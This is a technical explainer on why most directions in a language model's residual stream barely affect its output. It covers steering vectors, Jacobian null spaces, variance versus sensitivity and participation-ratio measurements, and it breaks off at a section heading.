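# Effective-subspace analysis of steering: why most directions in a model's activations have little effect on its behaviour

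## Steering vectors, null spaces and effective subspaces

Steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal activations to make the text more polite or cheerful, for example. Effective-subspace analysis tries to explain why some steering vectors have a large effect and others almost none. Its central claim is that the output responds strongly to only a few tens of the thousands of directions in which an activation can move. If that is right, most of a typical steering vector has little effect on the output, and two very different steering vectors can have the same effect.

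### How a steering vector works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768; in Llama-3.1-8B it is 4,096. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it, editing the stream changes what the model does. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering towards several values at once, notes that such an edit takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

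Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For one vector, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at the same layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. In a later run they multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at that layer. The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered and with a declaration of love when the vector was added. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

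Much of the later work averages over many examples instead of trusting one pair. The result is the difference-in-means vector, also called CAA (for contrastive activation addition) or DiffMeans:

v = (mean of h over examples with the trait) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Here h is the residual stream at one layer. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, for instance, computed such a vector from 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits, among them formality and truthfulness. To steer, one replaces h at the chosen layer with

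h′ = h + αv

where the number α sets the strength.

The subtraction guarantees only that the two sets of activations differ along v. This recipe does not take into account what the later layers do with v.

### The linear algebra

Suppose someone nudges h by a small vector δ. Every logit shifts a little, and the Jacobian J collects the rates at which the logits shift. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d coordinates of h, and it predicts the change in the logits, Δz, as

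Δz ≈ Jδ

For a steering vector, the prediction is αJv, a first-order approximation that is good for small steps. J depends on h, so strictly speaking every context has its own Jacobian.

The null space of a matrix is the set of directions that the matrix sends to zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives the usual definition for a weight matrix W:

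N(W) = {v : Wv = 0}

A steering vector in the null space of J would leave the logits unchanged, to first order. Directions that a matrix maps exactly to zero are rare in trained models, and researchers often use "null space" to include directions that the matrix shrinks almost to zero.

The covariance matrix describes the activations themselves. One collects h over many prompts, subtracts the mean h̄ and averages:

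C = average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the variance of the activations along u. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions that satisfy Cu = λu, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector. Principal component analysis (PCA) sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, and the participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues into an effective number of directions. The variance can be spread very unevenly across directions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 directions held 90% of the variance after one of the early layers.

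Projection picks out the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace S. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span S, the projection of v is

Pv = QQᵀv

and the remainder, v − Pv, is perpendicular to S. The share of the squared length that falls inside, ε = ‖Pv‖²/‖v‖², is the energy fraction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) splits a difference-in-means vector in this way and proves that the remainder has a cosine of √(1 − ε) with the original. The arithmetic is worth a moment. If a tenth of the vector's energy lies in S, the cosine between the vector and what is left after removing that tenth is about 0.95. A vector can therefore lose the only part that affects the output and still look almost the same as before.

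Cosine similarity is the standard measure of overlap between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖‖w‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Two isotropic random directions (drawn with no preferred orientation) in a d-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. By comparison, even a cosine of 0.1 makes two directions look related.

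### The thesis

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, conclude that "only a low-rank, context-dependent subspace affects the model's output". The median number of directions in this subspace ranged from 23 to 47 across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, or roughly 1% of the width of the residual stream. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) similarly reports, using a Jacobian averaged over contexts, that a small number of directions in Gemma-2-2B account for most of the effect on later computation. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that if J has a large null space, infinitely many vectors steer the model identically, so one vector's success does not show that it is how the model represents honesty or formality.

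Cosine similarity gives equal weight to agreement in every direction. If the model's output hardly depends on most directions, the cosine between two vectors mainly measures agreement or disagreement that doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. Projecting both vectors onto the effective subspace before comparing them corrects this.

Several results suggest that raw cosines between steering vectors are misleading. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference, had cosines no higher than 0.086 but shifted the model's behaviour along one shared axis of agency. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and obtained vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about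 equally well. By contrast, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B that had no effect on behaviour. These results fit the thesis that most directions have little effect, but they also fit other explanations. A model might have several separate routes to the same behaviour, all of them sensitive, which is roughly how the paper on the five traits interprets its result.

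A similar idea appeared earlier in neuroscience. Neurons in the motor cortex drive the muscles, yet they are active well before a movement begins, while the muscles stay still. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, recorded from monkeys that were preparing to move and found that the changes in activity cancelled out in the neurons' combined output. For example, if a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' activity, one can rise while the other falls by the same amount, and the muscle receives the same input. They called such patterns "output-null" and the patterns that do reach the muscles "output-potent". This account may not hold everywhere in the brain. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found that preparatory firing in an eye-movement area predicts the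 coming movement, which counts against a null-space explanation there.

### Variance and sensitivity

In the monkeys' cortex, activity varied a good deal along directions to which the muscles were not sensitive. A language model's activations can likewise vary a good deal along directions to which its output is not sensitive. The term "effective subspace" tends to obscure this difference between variation and sensitivity, because researchers use it for subspaces computed from two different matrices.

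The leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C span the high-variance subspace, where activations differ most from prompt to prompt. The sensitive subspace is defined using the Jacobian J. A unit step along u changes the logits by Ju, whose squared length is uᵀJᵀJu, so the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ span this subspace. Shafran and Geva also weight the logits by the tokens' probabilities, so that a change in the logit of a very unlikely token counts for little. The two subspaces need not coincide, because C depends on the prompts and the layers below, while J depends on the layers above.

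Suppose a residual stream has three coordinates. The first varies enormously across prompts but does not affect the logits. The second varies a little and does affect them. The third never varies, but changing it would affect the logits strongly. The steering vectors (3, 1, 0) and (−3, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look nearly opposed. Their cosine similarity is −1 within the high-variance subspace (the first coordinate) but 1 within the sensitive subspace (the second and third), and they change the logits identically. A difference-in-means vector computed from these prompts would have no component along the third coordinate, to which the logits are most sensitive, because that coordinate has the same mean in any two groups of prompts.

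Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction "causally disconnected" if activations differ along it between two prompts but it lies in the null space of everything downstream. They call a direction "dormant" if changing the activation along it could change the output, but the activation has the same value along it on both prompts. They showed that adding one of each gives a direction that can mislead an experimenter who copies the activation's value along it from one prompt to the other. That value differs between the prompts because of the disconnected part, so copying it also moves the activation along the dormant part. The output then changes as if the experimenter had found the variable the model itself uses. Their examples come mainly from activations inside a layer, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

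The directions along which activations vary most can have little effect on a model's output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, added perturbations of equal length to the final residual stream of GPT-2 small and measured the change in next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between probability distributions, here in nats). Perturbations along the eight most sensitive directions changed the probabilities by 6.0 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 0.12 for the eight directions of highest variance. For this layer of this model, the high-variance subspace is therefore a worse choice of effective subspace than a random one.

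However, high variance does not always mean low sensitivity. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5, Quemy found that subspaces ranked by variance and by effect on the logits roughly coincided. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) makes the general point that high variance implies neither high nor low sensitivity. The steering vectors in that paper, which were trained directly, had only 1% to 2% of their energy in the top tenth of directions by variance, compared with about 10% for an isotropic random direction. Those small components could still have a large effect if the output is very sensitive to them.

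Experiments that delete directions from a model's activations rule out the claim that all but a few directions are useless, but a few could still dominate the effects of steering. Across six models, Quemy found that next-token prediction needs 70% to 90% of the stream's width to keep perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) within 5% of normal. When Salfati kept only the 64 highest-variance directions in several layers of GPT-2, about 99% of the variance, perplexity rose from 47 to 524. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, which suits deletion because removing a direction matters if activations use it and the output responds to it. Variance is irrelevant to steering, because the experimenter chooses how far to move the activations. A strict tolerance for error also brings in hundreds of directions that each contribute a little.

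Salfati also found that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was roughly uniform across GPT-2's 768 dimensions, which is harder to explain. The uniformity may be partly due to the test moving activations along the PCA directions. Directions chosen without regard to the Jacobian J can mix sensitive and insensitive components, so sensitivity can look uniform even when J is sharply concentrated. Averaging would also hide a sensitive subspace that changes with context.

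### Two meanings of "null space"

The confusion gets worse because authors use "null space" for the complement of both subspaces. On the sensitivity side, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes an effective null space of the unembedding matrix W_U, where the singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches each direction, drop close to zero at around the 755th. In GPT-2 that leaves about a dozen directions, far fewer than the thousands that the thesis about middle layers requires. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the weakest directions of W_U hold a substantial part of the residual stream's length, and finds evidence that the model uses one of them to adjust how spread out its predictions are. This works through the normalisation step, which rescales the whole stream before W_U is applied, so a direction in the null space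 of one matrix may still affect the output by another path.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) aims to make a model refuse harmful requests without changing its other answers. It computes the steering term from the activation with a learned matrix, and constrains that matrix to use only the activation's components along directions that activations from harmless prompts do not occupy. The steering term is therefore close to zero on harmless prompts. These directions form the null space of a matrix whose columns are the harmless activations, which is also the null space of their uncentred covariance matrix. This is a sensible use of the covariance, but it doesn't show how adding a vector along those directions would affect the output, which might change drastically.

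Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper uses both meanings of "null space". Their proof concerns the null space of the Jacobian, but they estimated its size from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. They found between 57 and 63 directions with variance above a small threshold in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and described the remaining 4,000 or so as semantically inert. They acknowledge that they did not directly verify that the two null spaces coincide. Quemy's measurements on GPT-2 give reason to doubt that they do, because random directions, which lie mostly outside the high-variance subspace, moved the output almost five times as far as high-variance directions.

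## The linear argument that most directions have little effect

The argument that many directions are wasted starts from the first-order prediction αJv. Steering with v changes the logits from z to approximately

z + αJv

Now take any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 and steer with v + v₀ instead. The logits become approximately

z + αJ(v + v₀) = z + αJv + αJv₀ = z + αJv

which is the same as before. Multiplying v₀ by any number β makes no difference, so a single null direction gives infinitely many steering vectors with the same first-order effect.

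### Proposition 1

Venkatesh and Kurapath formalise this as Proposition 1 of their paper. They consider an experimenter who can read and edit the activations at one layer, and they call two steering vectors equivalent if they produce the same output for every prompt and every strength α. According to the proposition, within the linear approximation every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it.

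The argument requires three assumptions. The later layers must be smooth enough for J to exist almost everywhere. The prompts must be varied enough that different levels of the trait produce different activations. J must also have a rank of at least 1, so that steering can affect the output. The argument does not require the model to encode the trait linearly.

Their illustration has three activation coordinates and two outputs, with a J that keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third:

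J(v₁, v₂, v₃) = (v₁, v₂)

The null space of this J is the third axis, so the steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) both change the output by (2, 1), although their cosine similarity is only 0.04.

None of the three assumptions guarantees that J has a null space, which the conclusion requires. The assumption about rank sets a minimum, but the argument needs the rank to be below d. Venkatesh and Kurapath add this premise inside the proof, on the grounds that the effective rank of J is often below d in large models. Each context also has its own Jacobian, so for the conclusion to hold for "every prompt", v₀ has to lie in the null space of all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the model's weights determine these null directions, so testing more prompts would not eliminate them, but they did not compute the Jacobians to check.

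### Small singular values instead of a null space

A matrix with fewer rows than columns always has a null space, as in the example with two outputs and three coordinates. But the Jacobian of a language model has more rows than columns. In the smallest GPT-2 it is 50,257 by 768, so its rank can be as high as 768, and at that rank it would have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this.

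GPT-2 does have one direction that is exactly null. Every layer reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that subtracting the mean removes the stream's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore has no effect on the model's output, at any layer, for any prompt and at any strength. So Proposition 1 is true of GPT-2 even without the linear approximation, but this null space has only one dimension out of 768, and almost none of a typical steering vector would lie along it. Llama models lack even this null direction because they use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

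In practice, the argument relies on J having many small singular values. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore define an effective rank, which counts only the singular values above some fraction of the largest, such as 1%. This weakens the conclusion, because one can no longer add βv₀ to v for any β without noticeably changing the output. If a unit step along v₀ changes the logits 1% as much as a unit step along the most sensitive direction, a step 100 times longer along v₀ changes them just as much as that unit step. The vectors equivalent to v fill a long but bounded region around it, and the region's size depends on how large a change in the output one ignores.

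### Measuring the change in the output

Shafran and Geva measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before steering, p, and after it, p′. They use probabilities rather than logits to decide which changes to ignore, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Let A(z) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all tokens i. If steering changes the logits by Δz, then

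KL(p ‖ p′) = A(z + Δz) − A(z) − pᵀΔz

The gradient of A is p, so the first-order part of A(z + Δz) − A(z) cancels the last term. The second-order part remains. It involves the second derivatives of A, which form the matrix

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

This is also the Jacobian of the softmax function. The divergence is thus about ½ΔzᵀFΔz, and substituting Δz ≈ αJv gives

KL ≈ (α²/2) vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

with an error that grows as α³.

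ΔzᵀFΔz is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose steering raises one token's logit by 1. If the token had a probability of 0.1 before steering, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the predicted divergence is half that, 0.045 nats (the exact value is 0.059). If the token had a probability of 0.0001, the predicted divergence is only 0.00005 nats. Shafran and Geva call the square root of the variance, √(vᵀGv), the capacity of v.

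Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, independently derived the same matrix, which they note is also the Gauss–Newton matrix used in optimisation. They computed it exactly for GPT-2 small and found that its eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The divergence is proportional to the eigenvalue and to the square of the step length, so a direction whose eigenvalue is a million times smaller needs a step a thousand times longer to have the same effect. For most purposes, directions with such small eigenvalues can be treated as a null space, although a long enough step along them still has an effect.

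Wang and colleagues use G to design steering vectors that shift a concept by a set amount while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. When G has a null space, this problem has infinitely many solutions, because adding a vector v₀ with Gv₀ = 0 does not alter the predictions to second order. This is the same ambiguity as in Proposition 1. They choose the shortest solution by convention, since the solutions cannot be told apart by their effect on the output.

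### Active subspaces

Applied mathematicians had already developed a similar method for engineering simulations, in which one result may depend on hundreds of uncertain inputs. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, take a function f with a single output, compute its gradient at many inputs and form the matrix

M = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

Each eigenvalue of M is the average squared slope of f along the corresponding eigenvector. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace, a term Constantine and colleagues take from a 2010 thesis by Russi. Their simplest example is f = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), which has two inputs but depends only on the combination 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. It changes fastest along (0.7, 0.3) and not at all along (0.3, −0.7). They also prove that f is constant along the remaining directions when their eigenvalues are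 exactly zero, whereas small eigenvalues guarantee only that f is fairly flat on average. Later applications include *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014), where f is a measure of the cell's performance.

Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, extended the method to functions with several outputs. Their matrix is the average of JᵀRJ, where R specifies how to measure a change in the outputs. Replacing R with F gives the average of G over contexts, except that F varies with context while R is fixed. In one of their examples, changing R changes the low-dimensional approximation. Similarly, which directions count as sensitive in a language model depends on whether one measures logits, probabilities or something else.

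Zahm and colleagues want to approximate f on the inputs that normally occur, so their error bound multiplies the sensitivity matrix G by the covariance of the inputs. If the inputs hardly vary along some direction, the approximation can ignore that direction, even if f is steep along it. Salfati's measure of importance treats such directions in much the same way. The variance of the inputs doesn't matter for steering, so G alone is the right matrix for that purpose.

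An active subspace also averages over inputs, whereas G describes a single context, and the two can differ greatly. For example, at any given point, f = x₁² + x₂² is sensitive only to movement towards or away from the origin, which is one direction out of two. Averaged over points all around the origin, f is equally sensitive to movement in every direction. A language model could likewise have a few sensitive directions in each context but many overall.

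### The dilution rule

Suppose the output responds equally to every direction in a k-dimensional sensitive subspace S and not at all to directions perpendicular to S. Then k eigenvalues of G equal some number λ, and the rest are zero. A unit vector inside S has a capacity of √λ, while any other unit vector r has a smaller capacity of √λ · ‖Pr‖, where P is the projection onto S.

Let r be an isotropic random direction, and choose perpendicular axes so that k of them lie in S. The d squared coordinates of r add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages 1/d. The k coordinates in S therefore hold an average energy fraction of k/d. Taking the square root gives the dilution rule:

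(capacity of r) / (capacity of a unit vector in S) ≈ √(k/d)

For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096 and Shafran and Geva's median estimate of k is about 47, so the ratio is about 0.11. Individual random vectors typically differ from this by about 10%. A random vector must be about nine times longer than a vector inside S to have the same effect. At equal length, it produces a KL divergence 87 times smaller, because the divergence depends on the square of the capacity.

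A vector with a fraction ε of its energy in S has √ε times the effect of a vector of the same length that lies entirely in S. A random vector therefore has 11% of that effect, even though about 99% of its energy lies outside S and has no effect.

Shafran and Geva found that difference-in-means vectors have only 1.9 times the capacity of random directions of the same length. Under the rule, their energy fraction should be about 1.9² ≈ 3.6 times that of a random vector, or around 4% for Llama. The estimate is crude, since the 1.9 comes from four models and adds up effects on nine output positions. Still, it suggests that even when a vector is computed to capture a concept, most of its energy is in directions with little effect.

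Sensitivity actually varies across S. The average of rᵀGr is still the sum of the eigenvalues divided by d, however uneven they are, but how a random vector compares with a direction in S depends on which direction one chooses. Compared with the most sensitive direction, a random vector is even weaker than the rule suggests.

Capacity measures how much the output changes, not whether it becomes more polite or honest. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on this distinction to explain why random perturbations barely affect a trait. They argue that most of the perturbation falls in the null space and the rest changes the logits haphazardly. The haphazard changes would explain the weak effect on the trait even if J had no null space, so an experiment that scores only the trait can't show that a random vector leaves the output unchanged.

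### Where the linear approximation fails

J describes the model at h and changes as steering moves the activation away from h, so a direction that is null at h may not stay null. Suppose a logit is the product of two coordinates, z = x₁x₂, and the activation is (0, 1). Then J = (1, 0), so v₀ = (0, 1) is a null direction, and moving along it alone never changes the logit. Steering along v = (1, 0) with strength α raises the logit by α. If βv₀ is also added, the total increase is α(1 + β), so the null direction controls how strongly the steering vector works. Transformers contain many such products, because attention multiplies quantities that it computes from the activations.

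Venkatesh and Kurapath infer from trait scores that the nonlinear error is negligible for strengths up to 3. Shafran and Geva tested the quadratic formula more directly by adding 64 random unit vectors at 14 strengths between 0.3 and 128, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed one. (The strengths in the two papers are not comparable, since Venkatesh and Kurapath do not rescale their vectors to unit length.) Random directions are an easy test, however, because by the dilution rule a random vector of length 128 in Llama has about the same predicted effect as a vector of length 14 inside the sensitive subspace. The formula should therefore become unreliable at much lower strengths for vectors aimed at that subspace. Wang and colleagues limit the nonlinear error by steering in a series of steps and, on GPT-2 small, recomputing G after each one.

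Normalisation causes a different kind of failure, which depends on the length of the added vector. LayerNorm and RMSNorm both divide the stream by a measure of its size. Adding a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and r times as long makes the stream √(1 + r²) times longer, by Pythagoras, so normalisation shrinks the original activation to 1/√(1 + r²) of the size it would otherwise have. (With LayerNorm, this applies after subtracting the mean.) This factor is 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.995 for r = 0.1. When r is small, the shrinkage is proportional to r², so a first-order formula leaves it out.

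If w is added just before the unembedding and W_U sends it to zero, every logit difference shrinks by this factor. A lead of 4 between the top two tokens becomes 2.8, and the odds between them drop from 55 to 1 to 17 to 1. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the probability distribution is flatter, so sampled text will be more varied. At a middle layer the effect is harder to predict, because each later layer receives a weakened version of the original activation.

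Together with the dilution rule, this means that the wasted part of a steering vector does harm. A vector inside S that is a tenth as long as the activation lengthens the stream by at most about 10%, and by only 0.5% if it is perpendicular to the activation. A random vector with the same first-order effect would be almost as long as the activation and would shrink everything else to about 0.73 of its size. Increasing α can make up for a vector that lies mostly outside S, but it also weakens the signals that the model's other computations use.

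### Neurons that work through normalisation

Trained models contain neurons that use this effect. Researchers studying GPT-2 had found neurons in its last layer with large output weights that barely affected the logits. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights that serve no purpose. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* explains what these "entropy neurons" do. In GPT-2 small, they write almost entirely into the effective null space of the unembedding matrix W_U. This increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm scales down all the logits.

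The evidence comes from fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and measuring the change in the model's loss, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it held constant. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed a lot for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, holding the scale constant removed most of the effect. The paper found entropy neurons in several model families, at sizes up to LLaMA2 7B. These neurons change how spread out the predictions are but seldom change the most likely token.

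Because J includes the final normalisation, the directions these neurons write to need not be in its null space. If the stream already has a component along such a direction, adding more of it lengthens the stream to first order, which J captures. J does not capture the lengthening when the direction is perpendicular to the stream, because the effect is then second-order.

Baroni and colleagues later confirmed the role of normalisation by removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models so that a constant could replace the standard deviation in every LayerNorm. Fixing any of the top three entropy neurons at its average value increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone also weakened these neurons, so LayerNorm may not account for the whole difference. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons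 before and after post-training, which suggests that these neurons do not explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons help regulate how much a model copies from its prompt.

Baroni and colleagues also measured the errors from ignoring normalisation. Interpretability researchers often treat the LayerNorm scale as constant when they estimate an attention head's direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, the error in these estimates averaged 49% of the size of the effects. Removing LayerNorm eliminated that error, but it did not improve first-order estimates of the effect of replacing the residual stream at a given position with its value from another prompt. For edits that large, most of the error seems to come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

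## Counting active directions with the participation ratio

The dilution rule takes k, the number of directions in the sensitive subspace, as given. It also assumes that k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Real eigenvalues usually decline gradually, with no obvious place to stop counting. The participation ratio (PR) condenses all of them into one number:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If k eigenvalues equal λ and the rest are zero, the numerator is k²λ² and the denominator is kλ², so the PR is k. It is therefore 1 when activations vary along a single direction and d when they vary equally along all d. Otherwise it lies in between and need not be a whole number. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the spectrum, but this is loose because spectra of very different shapes can have the same PR.

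If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along eigenvector i, the formula becomes

PR = 1 / Σpᵢ²

Squaring makes small shares negligible, so the largest ones dominate the sum. The PR cannot exceed 1/p₁², where p₁ is the largest share. If one direction has half of the variance, the PR is at most 4, however many directions share the other half.

The measure comes from physics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses it to measure the diversity of models' answers and credits it to Bell and Dean, who in 1970 were studying how many atoms take part in each vibration of a glass. Physicists also use its reciprocal, Σpᵢ², called the "inverse participation ratio". Neuroscientists later adopted the PR to count the dimensions in the activity of a population of neurons. Recent machine-learning papers often cite one of two neuroscience papers from 2017, by Gao and colleagues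 or by Litwin-Kumar and colleagues.

The formula works for any set of non-negative numbers. It counts directions of variance when applied to the covariance matrix C, and directions to which the output responds when applied to the sensitivity matrix G. The value for C also determines how large a cosine to expect between two covariance-matched random directions. All the measurements in this section concern variance, so they don't show how many directions affect the output.

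### Threshold ranks and entropy

The simplest alternative is a threshold rank, which depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. One version counts the eigenvalues above some cut-off. Another counts the leading directions needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%.

The entropy-based effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, avoids a cut-off:

effective rank = exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ)

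It also equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Otherwise it is larger than the PR, because it gives more weight to small eigenvalues. The table compares the measures on spectra that the next two subsections discuss.

| Eigenvalues | PR | Entropy-based rank | Directions for 90% of the total | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 10 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 99 |
| One of 1000 and 99 of 10 | 3.9 | 20 | 81 | 100 |
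| 1/i for i = 1 to 4,096 | 48 | 431 | 1,683 | 4,096 |

Papers also differ in which values they put into these formulas. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) follows Roy and Vetterli in using the singular values of the activation matrix. For centred data, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so a large direction stands out much less with singular values. Using them would raise the entropy-based rank in the second row of the table from 20 to 88.

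The same ambiguity affects the PR. For example, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) applies the formula to the singular values of a matrix of regression coefficients. In the second row, using singular values would raise the PR from 3.9 to 60. A reported "effective dimension" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula and the numbers used in it.

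### One large eigenvalue can hide the rest

Suppose a covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 1000 and 99 of 10. The eigenvalues add up to 1,990 and their squares to 1,009,900, so

PR = 1,990² / 1,009,900 ≈ 3.9

Without the largest eigenvalue, the PR would be 99. Adding that direction lowers the PR to about 4, even though the activations vary exactly as before along the other 99 directions, which hold half of the variance.

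Trained models have far more extreme spectra. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. At layer 14 of 28, one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The entropy-based rank was 1.06 and the PR can't have been more than 1/0.995², or about 1.01, so both measures count about one active dimension. Wang then rescaled every token's activation to the same length, so that no token could contribute more than any other. The largest share of variance in any one direction dropped to 5.8%, and the entropy-based rank rose to 309.

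The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates, and their size varies between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, whereas those in Llama-3-8B grow gradually to between 30 and 40 in the final layers. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions hold 50% to 90% of the variance there, while models without them need hundreds of directions to account for that much. A difference in raw PR between a Qwen model and a Llama model could therefore reflect little more than a few huge coordinates.

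A low PR can't establish that the lower-variance dimensions are unimportant to the model's computation, because it compares only the sizes of the variances and doesn't test how later layers use the activations. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) nevertheless draws that conclusion. It reports that in a 2-billion-parameter model, the PR of the activations in the feed-forward (MLP) part of each layer fell below 5% of the layer's width by about layer 10, and it attributes this to outlier dimensions that make the others "computationally insignificant".

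Rescaling each token is a reasonable remedy because every layer normalises the stream before using it, but it does not make the different measures agree. At the last layer of the same Qwen model, where massive activations are much less of a problem, the largest direction held 13.4% of the raw variance, which limits the PR to at most 56. The entropy-based rank was 193, and RankMe, which is also entropy-based but uses singular values, was 771.

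### A long tail counts for little

Now suppose the eigenvalues decline smoothly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/4,096. They add up to about 8.90 and their squares to about 1.645, so

PR ≈ 8.90² / 1.645 ≈ 48

The first 48 eigenvalues add up to 4.46, only half of the total. The other 4,048 directions account for the other half, and it takes 1,683 directions to reach 90%, so the activations are not confined to a 48-dimensional subspace.

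The same gap appears in real activations. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps and measured the last layer after rescaling the tokens. The entropy-based rank was 175, but capturing 95% of the variance took 690 of the 1,024 directions.

The PR counts active directions, but it does not determine how many leading eigenvectors to keep. It depends only on the eigenvalues, so two models can have the same PR and share none of their leading directions. How much variance can acceptably be lost is a separate decision, and even keeping nearly all of it may not preserve the model's performance. In Salfati's experiment on GPT-2, perplexity rose more than tenfold with 99% of the variance intact.

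A higher PR does not necessarily mean a better model. Oskin trained small transformers under a penalty that pushed every layer's activations towards the directions the model uses to compute its prediction. The PR in the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14, but perplexity and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the range of ordinary training runs. Inserting a fixed rotation between two layers roughly doubled the PR, also without changing the model's quality. Wang found that the entropy-based rank could rise as a model got worse. Repeatedly fine-tuning on the same eight examples left the loss on other text 75% higher than ordinary fine-tuning did, while the rank was 329 rather than 175.

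### The number of activations limits the count

Researchers estimate C from a finite number of activations, n. After subtracting the mean, n activations span at most n − 1 directions, so every further eigenvalue of the estimated matrix is exactly zero, whatever the model does. The PR is also too low. For independent, normally distributed activations,

1 / (measured PR) ≈ 1 / (true PR) + 1/n

If activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, a sample of 200 activations would give a PR of about 191 instead of 4,096. The error is smaller when the true PR is well below n. With the 1/i spectrum, for example, 200 activations would give about 39 instead of 48.

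The measured participation ratio depends on which activations are sampled as well as how many. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, and prompts that follow a template may differ in only a few ways.

### Measurements in residual streams

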